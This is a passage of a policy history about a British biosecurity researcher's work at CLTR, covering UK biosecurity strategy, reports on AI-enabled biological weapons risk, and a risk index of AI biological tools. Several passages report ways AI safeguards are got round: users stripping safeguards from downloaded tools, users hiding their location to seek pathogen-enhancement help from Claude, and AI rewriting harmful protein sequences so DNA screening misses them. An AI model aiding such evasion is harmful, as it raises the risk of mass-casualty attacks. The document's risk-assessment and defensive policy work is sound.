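Nelson's next attempt was part of a broader report. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) set out how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, meaning disasters that could kill at least a tenth of humanity or end its prospects. Toby Ord was a philosopher at FHI, and Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran CLTR, which published the report. The report lists eleven authors, and Nelson, who was by then on CLTR's board, contributed to the biosecurity section with Lewis and Piers Millett.

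The biosecurity recommendations were more practical than the earlier ones because three of the four had prices:

- give one body the job of preparing for every kind of biological threat (£1 million a year);
- offer a prize for metagenomic sequencing that works in hospitals (£3 million, once);
- set up the Biosecurity Leadership Council and appoint the liaison officer (£1 million a year);
- ensure that suppliers screen all synthetic DNA for dangerous pathogens, and regulate the machines that make it.

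The first three would have cost £5 million in the first year. Ord and his co-authors put the cost of COVID-19 to Britain in 2020 at over £300 billion, so this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a similar loss by one in 60,000. The comparison is persuasive, but it would also justify almost any cheap proposal. The small budget is also a drawback, because a body with £1 million a year could employ perhaps a dozen people, very few for the work Nelson and Lewis had in mind.

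In the United States, Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended the report to leaders around the world, but the article's headline came from the chapter on government risk management, not from Nelson's section.

### What the government did

The government replaced the 2018 strategy in June 2023. The new version kept the old aims of understanding, preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats, and set a target of making the country resilient to them by 2030. Each of its fifteen outcomes has a lead department, which partly addresses the complaint that nobody was accountable. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) covers the first two years.

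| What Nelson and her co-authors asked for | What the government had done by July 2025 |
|---|---|
| A minister responsible for dual-use research | Appointed a lead minister for biosecurity as a whole |
| A Biosecurity Leadership Council | Set up a Biological Security Leadership Council, later renamed the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel |
| One body to prepare for every biological threat | Set up a coordinating unit in the Cabinet Office, but no separate institute |
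| A map of the full range of risks | Released the first version of a Biothreats Radar |
| A liaison between bioscience and security | Reported no such post |
| Screening of all synthetic DNA | Published voluntary guidance, with the option of making it law |
| Metagenomic sequencing in hospitals | Ran it in 10 NHS trusts, with plans for up to 30 |

The council is the closest match, at least in its original name. Its members include people from industry, universities and think tanks, and it had met six times by the time of the report. But it differs from the 2019 design in ways that the new name reflects. Vallance chairs it alone, whereas Nelson's group wanted a second chair from outside government. It belongs to the science department, where officials want "pro-innovation" rules, while the group wanted the Home Office to lead on dual-use research. It also concentrates on engineering biology,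 though the group had wanted a council that covered all of biosecurity.

The Cabinet Office unit is closer to the task force that the Joint Committee requested than to the institute. It includes outside experts as well as officials, and its job is to coordinate the strategy across departments. The government has also promised more than £1 billion for a network of National Biosecurity Centres. The money is for large scientific facilities, including the rebuilding of the animal health laboratories at Weybridge in Surrey. Despite its name, the network has little in common with the centre that Nelson's group proposed, which was meant to change laboratory culture.

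The Biothreats Radar is a set of screens for ministers and senior officials. It combines public information with official assessments of threats to people, animals and plants, and shows the health system's capacity. It collects no samples, so it cannot replace the surveillance that Nelson described to the Lords. A national biosurveillance network is supposed to feed into it, but by mid-2025 the government had completed only pilot projects for that network.

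The government was also partly addressing her complaint about influenza. It was finishing a plan for any pandemic that spreads through the air, and meant to adapt it afterwards to diseases that spread by food and water, touch, blood, sex or insects. Planning by route of transmission means that officials do not have to guess the pathogen in advance.

None of these matches shows that Nelson influenced the government. Ministers had promised a point of contact for dual-use research before her group complained that it was missing. The pandemic would have forced a new strategy anyway, and the Joint Committee, Outhwaite and many others were asking for stronger leadership at the same time. The council's name could have been copied from the Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which Whitehall already had.

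There is better evidence that people in Parliament knew the proposals. Lord Browne and Lord Rees, who questioned Nelson in the Lords, both endorsed *Future Proof* in writing, as did two members of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, Baroness Neville-Jones and Lord Harris. The committee cites the 2019 submission in three footnotes. One supports a warning about dual-use research. The other two concern criminals and hackers who might exploit the pandemic, which the submission can support only in a general way because it was written before the pandemic began. The committee gives no source for its recommendation of a national centre.

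Nelson received more direct acknowledgement in the United States. She had told the Lords about a recent American report on technologies for detecting and responding to pandemics, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2021) thanks her by name for helping to gather the information behind its recommendations. The British government does not credit her or her co-authors in its implementation report.

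## Biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Nelson then joined the staff of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which had published *Future Proof*. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded the centre, originally called Alpenglow, to connect policymakers with academics who study extreme risks. Both came from the Department for International Development, where Mercer had been head of external affairs and a speechwriter for the secretary of state. Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments in all, according to her biography at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CLTR works on AI, biological threats and how governments manage risk, and it places specialists in government.

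Nelson was not one of CLTR's founders, but she was on its board when *Future Proof* came out in 2021. In December of that year, CLTR was hiring the first employees to join what it called its "two-person founding team", according to Longterm Wiki's *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*. It then appointed Sophie Rose to build up the biosecurity programme. Rose had a master's degree in infectious disease epidemiology and had co-founded 1Day Sooner, a non-profit for people willing to take part in high-impact medical studies. Nearly 40,000 people had expressed interest in a trial that would deliberately infect volunteers with COVID-19, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR appoints Sophie Rose to lead its biosecurity policy work*.

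Nelson joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) as Head of Biosecurity Policy in 2022 or 2023. Rose was already a senior analyst when CLTR announced the appointment, and the two published a report together in 2023. By April 2026, CLTR's team page listed Nelson as Director of Biosecurity Policy, her most recent post on record.

The centre's work now extends beyond British policy. According to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, the biosecurity unit sent written evidence to the European Union's consultation on a Biotech Act in November 2025, and CLTR itself later reported that its recommendations had been included.

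### From intention to release

The report *AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development* came out in 2023, the year Britain hosted its AI Safety Summit. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose explain that they followed a weapons project from the first malicious intention to a deliberate release and considered how AI might help at each step. This is close to the risk chain that Nelson had developed with Anders Sandberg and used to work out who would be likely to cause a disaster. She and Rose used it to find where AI might make a disaster more or less likely.

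Working step by step is more useful to a government because a general claim that AI helps people make biological weapons is hard to act on. If AI makes a particular step easier, somebody can usually make that step harder again, such as a software developer, a research funder or a company that sells DNA.

Nelson and Rose distinguished chatbots from AI-enabled biological tools, which are specialised models trained on biological data, for example to predict or design proteins. A chatbot can explain biology to people who know little about it, so the main worry is that it increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. A specialised tool is usually of little use to beginners, but it may let a skilled team do something it previously could not. These two groups correspond to the many weak actors and the few powerful ones in the Sandberg and Nelson model.

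The two kinds of AI also need different controls. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, a presentation for the research organisation RAND Europe, points out that the leading chatbots need enormous computing power, which governments can monitor or restrict. Many biological tools need only modest computing power and public data. Most safety rules for AI are also designed for chatbots that can refuse requests, whereas a biologist may download a specialised tool and run it in the laboratory.

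Nelson and Rose therefore grouped the tools by what they could do, how mature they were, and which uses might carry a high risk of misuse. They warned that overstating the threat could lead to rules that hold back vaccines and medicines, and that failing to recognise it could leave dangerous tools without safeguards. The threat is hard to judge because forecasters normally become well calibrated by comparing their predictions with what happened, and there is no record of AI-assisted biological attacks.

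Other researchers have used the report in arguments about regulation. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, cited it in comments to the US standards agency, NIST. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) takes up the point that developers could deliberately exploit loopholes if oversight covers too narrow a range of models, and applies it to ESM3, a family of protein models, and the European Union's AI Act. A law written with chatbots in mind could leave out a specialised model even if that model was more useful at one step of the chain.

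### What Britain should do about biological tools

Nelson and Rose then worked with James Smith and Richard Moulange on recommendations for the British government. Moulange has a doctorate in biostatistical machine learning from Cambridge and managed CLTR's policy on AI and biosecurity. The four wrote *The near-term impact of AI on biological misuse*, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites. They also wrote a separate paper on specialised tools, and Smith, Rose and colleagues summarise its recommendations in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*.

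They wanted the government to regularly assess the risk from the whole range of biological tools. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, would do this under the leadership of its parent science department, by reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts. Smith and colleagues did not think that evaluations, in which testers set a model tasks and mark the results, were yet a practical way to assess these tools, although they are a standard method for chatbots. One likely reason is that an expert can often mark a chatbot's answer by reading it, whereas the only sure way to check a tool's design for a new protein may be to make the protein, which nobody should do if it is dangerous.

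They also asked the institute and UK Research and Innovation to fund research on technical safeguards. A tool might refuse to produce harmful genetic sequences, reject requests that involve pathogens with pandemic potential, or reserve some functions for approved users. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, another member of CLTR's biosecurity staff, discusses the last approach, called managed access, in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Shifts the Offense-Defense Balance in Biosecurity*. Managed access works best when the tool runs on the developer's own computers. If users can download the whole tool, a determined user can probably remove the safeguard, and the developer can't take the tool back.

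The remaining recommendation was for the science department to write guidelines for responsible development. The guidelines would be voluntary at first, while officials looked into other ways to encourage compliance. Careless developers could ignore them, which is the same weakness Nelson had seen in the voluntary screening of DNA orders.

Smith and colleagues thought the risks and possible remedies were too poorly understood to define what a law should cover, so they did not propose one. Nelson had been more willing to regulate DNA synthesis, but that was an easier case. A DNA company sells a physical product to a known customer, and a screener can compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens. A biological tool may be a file on a university website, and it may have thousands of harmless uses. Starting with a survey of the tools was reasonable, although it meant the government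 would have few powers if the survey found something alarming.

### The Global Risk Index

In September 2025, CLTR and RAND Europe published their own survey of this kind, the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. The reference list of *BioTIER* (2026) gives the index's authors as Toby Webster, Moulange, Barbara Del Castello, James Walker, Sana Zakaria and Nelson. Biologists often put the senior author last, but it is not clear how the six divided the work.

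They began with eight categories of tool, for designing proteins, small molecules, viral vectors and genomes; predicting the properties of pathogens and how they interact with their hosts; modelling the immune system; and planning and automating experiments. (A viral vector is a modified virus that carries genes into cells, as in gene therapy.) A literature search produced 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The team identified 367 that might be among the most capable and chose 57 of them for detailed assessment.

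For each of these 57 tools, the team considered the capabilities somebody could misuse and how mature and available the tool was, then combined the results into an overall score. Considering both made sense because a powerful tool that nobody else can obtain is less of an immediate problem than one anybody can download.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
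| Amber | 15 | 26% | Case-by-case follow-up |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Several of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Vaccine developers want the same predictions to anticipate how a virus may change, so it is hard to ban such a tool without losing predictions that are useful for vaccine development.

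The figures for access are more worrying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that draws on the Index, gives the share of the most dangerous tools that were fully open-source as 61.5%, which is eight of the 13. Smith and colleagues' proposal for technical safeguards would do little about those eight now that people have copies. The surveyed tools came from 76 countries, and even the 57 finalists came from 24, so British guidelines could reach only some of the developers. Almost as many tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. (The review puts the total at 1,107 tools, not the 1,131 in Zakaria's slides.)

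About a quarter of the 57 tools were rated Red, but the proportion is probably smaller among the other thousand or so, because the team looked for tools near the frontier and chose the 57 to include a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities that could be misused. A Red rating measures what a tool might contribute to misuse, not the chance that somebody will use it to cause an outbreak.

Zakaria's recommendations include testing the priority tools urgently and in more depth, with evaluations and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system do harm. This goes further than the earlier CLTR paper but is compatible with it, because a survey can narrow more than a thousand tools, too many to evaluate in practice, to a manageable 13.

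The Index started to go out of date as soon as the search ended. RAND's 2026 follow-up, the Risk Index Observatory, is meant to fix this by updating the assessments continuously. RAND plans to search the web automatically for new tools, use a specialised language model to sort them, and pass the important ones to experts. It is also developing a calculator that will let developers estimate the risk of their own models before release. The estimates will depend on developers answering honestly, and RAND says a good score will not certify a tool as safe.

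A public ranking of dangerous tools would help somebody who wanted to misuse one choose which to use. RAND intends to publish summaries and share the detailed assessments only with trusted government users. This follows the advice that Nelson's FHI colleagues gave about hazardous information in 2018, but it makes the ratings harder for outside scientists to check.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites the Index in its October update. This is weaker evidence of outside interest than it would otherwise be, because Moulange was a scientific contributor to the International AI Safety Report on this subject, according to his introduction on 80,000 Hours.

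### How much AI adds to the risk

Nelson appears to have signed a joint statement on AI and biosecurity in July 2025. The AIxBio Global Forum (2025) expected AI to help scientists make vaccines and detect outbreaks, but said it also increased the risk of a deliberate or accidental release of a biological agent, including one that could cause a global catastrophe. A list of experts provided by NTI, the American non-profit that published the statement, includes Nelson and her former FHI colleague Piers Millett.

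Some researchers thought this concern went beyond the evidence. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues used the Sandberg and Nelson risk chain as the starting point for a review of published studies of chatbots and biological tools. They found that the research was at an early stage and often speculative, and concluded that the models then available did not pose an immediate risk.

Another objection is that biology is hard to do by following instructions. Sundaram, a researcher at CSER, emphasises tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and find hard to put into words. She thinks written instructions from a chatbot would probably not be enough to produce a usable weapon. AI may help most with design, but somebody still has to make and test the result.

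A hypothetical project shows why this matters so much. It has five independent steps, and the chance of success is 0.2 for the design, 0.05 for the laboratory work and 0.5 for each of the other three.

| What AI changes | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 800 |
| Design becomes certain to succeed | 1 in 160 |
| Laboratory work rises to 0.5 | 1 in 80 |
| Both | 1 in 16 |

Even a perfect design tool can raise the overall chance only fivefold, because the laboratory work remains just as hard. If AI can also coach people through that work, the two effects multiply and the chance rises fiftyfold. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI can provide that coaching.

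Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argue that current AI models increase the risk of biological weapons. They think safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, and that AI models can put into words much of what a technical project needs. After long conversations with three models from 2024, they concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user. The conversations are good evidence that the models had relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with it, since a beginner may not be able to carry out even accurate advice.

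A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 tested this more directly by giving novices a series of practical laboratory tasks. Few completed the series, and those with chatbots did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. That result supports Sundaram, but the trial tested beginners, using models that are now more than a year old. In his introduction to an interview with Moulange recorded in January 2026, Wiblin mentions research by the AI company Anthropic on biologists with doctorates. They did meaningfully better on weapons-relevant tasks with AI, and the benefit grew with each generation of models. AI may have first helped people who already had the practical skills, which a trial with novices would not detect.

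In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several new abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, that increase would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic from about 3% to 14%. These are informed guesses, and the specialists may share blind spots.

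The US National Academies judged in a March 2025 report that existing tools could not design a new virus. In January 2026 Zakaria described an experiment in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and then made working viruses from them. These viruses do not infect people, and skilled scientists did the laboratory work. Still, one of the limits that sceptics had relied on had shifted within a year. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon.

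The division between chatbots and biological tools, on which Nelson and Rose based their report, is also becoming less clear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, reports in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents now coordinate specialised tools. These agents can plan a task and carry it out with other software, so a person who could not use a protein-design program alone may be able to ask an agent to use it. Nelson and Rose had good reason to separate chatbots from biological tools in 2023, but a government that still regulates them separately could miss the danger of combining them.

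In an article described in the Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, argues that threat assessments still overrate what AI can do and underrate tacit knowledge. She also stresses how hard it is to join the stages of a project together. This is a useful criticism of any risk chain, including Nelson's, because a team can succeed at each step separately and still fail to combine them into a working programme.

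There is now some evidence that people want this kind of help, which makes it harder to treat misuse as purely hypothetical. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. But some researchers have legitimate reasons to ask such questions, and a request does not show that the user could have acted on the answer.

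Governments can act on much of this without settling who is right about tacit knowledge. In an August 2026 report, RAND called the threat potentially catastrophic yet manageable and proposed nine ways to reduce it, including protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). DNA synthesis screening is useful on either view, because an attacker with an AI-generated design may still have to order the DNA. But the screening will need regular updates. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found AI could rewrite the sequences of harmful proteins so that DNA companies' screening software missed them. Their discovery led to better detection methods.
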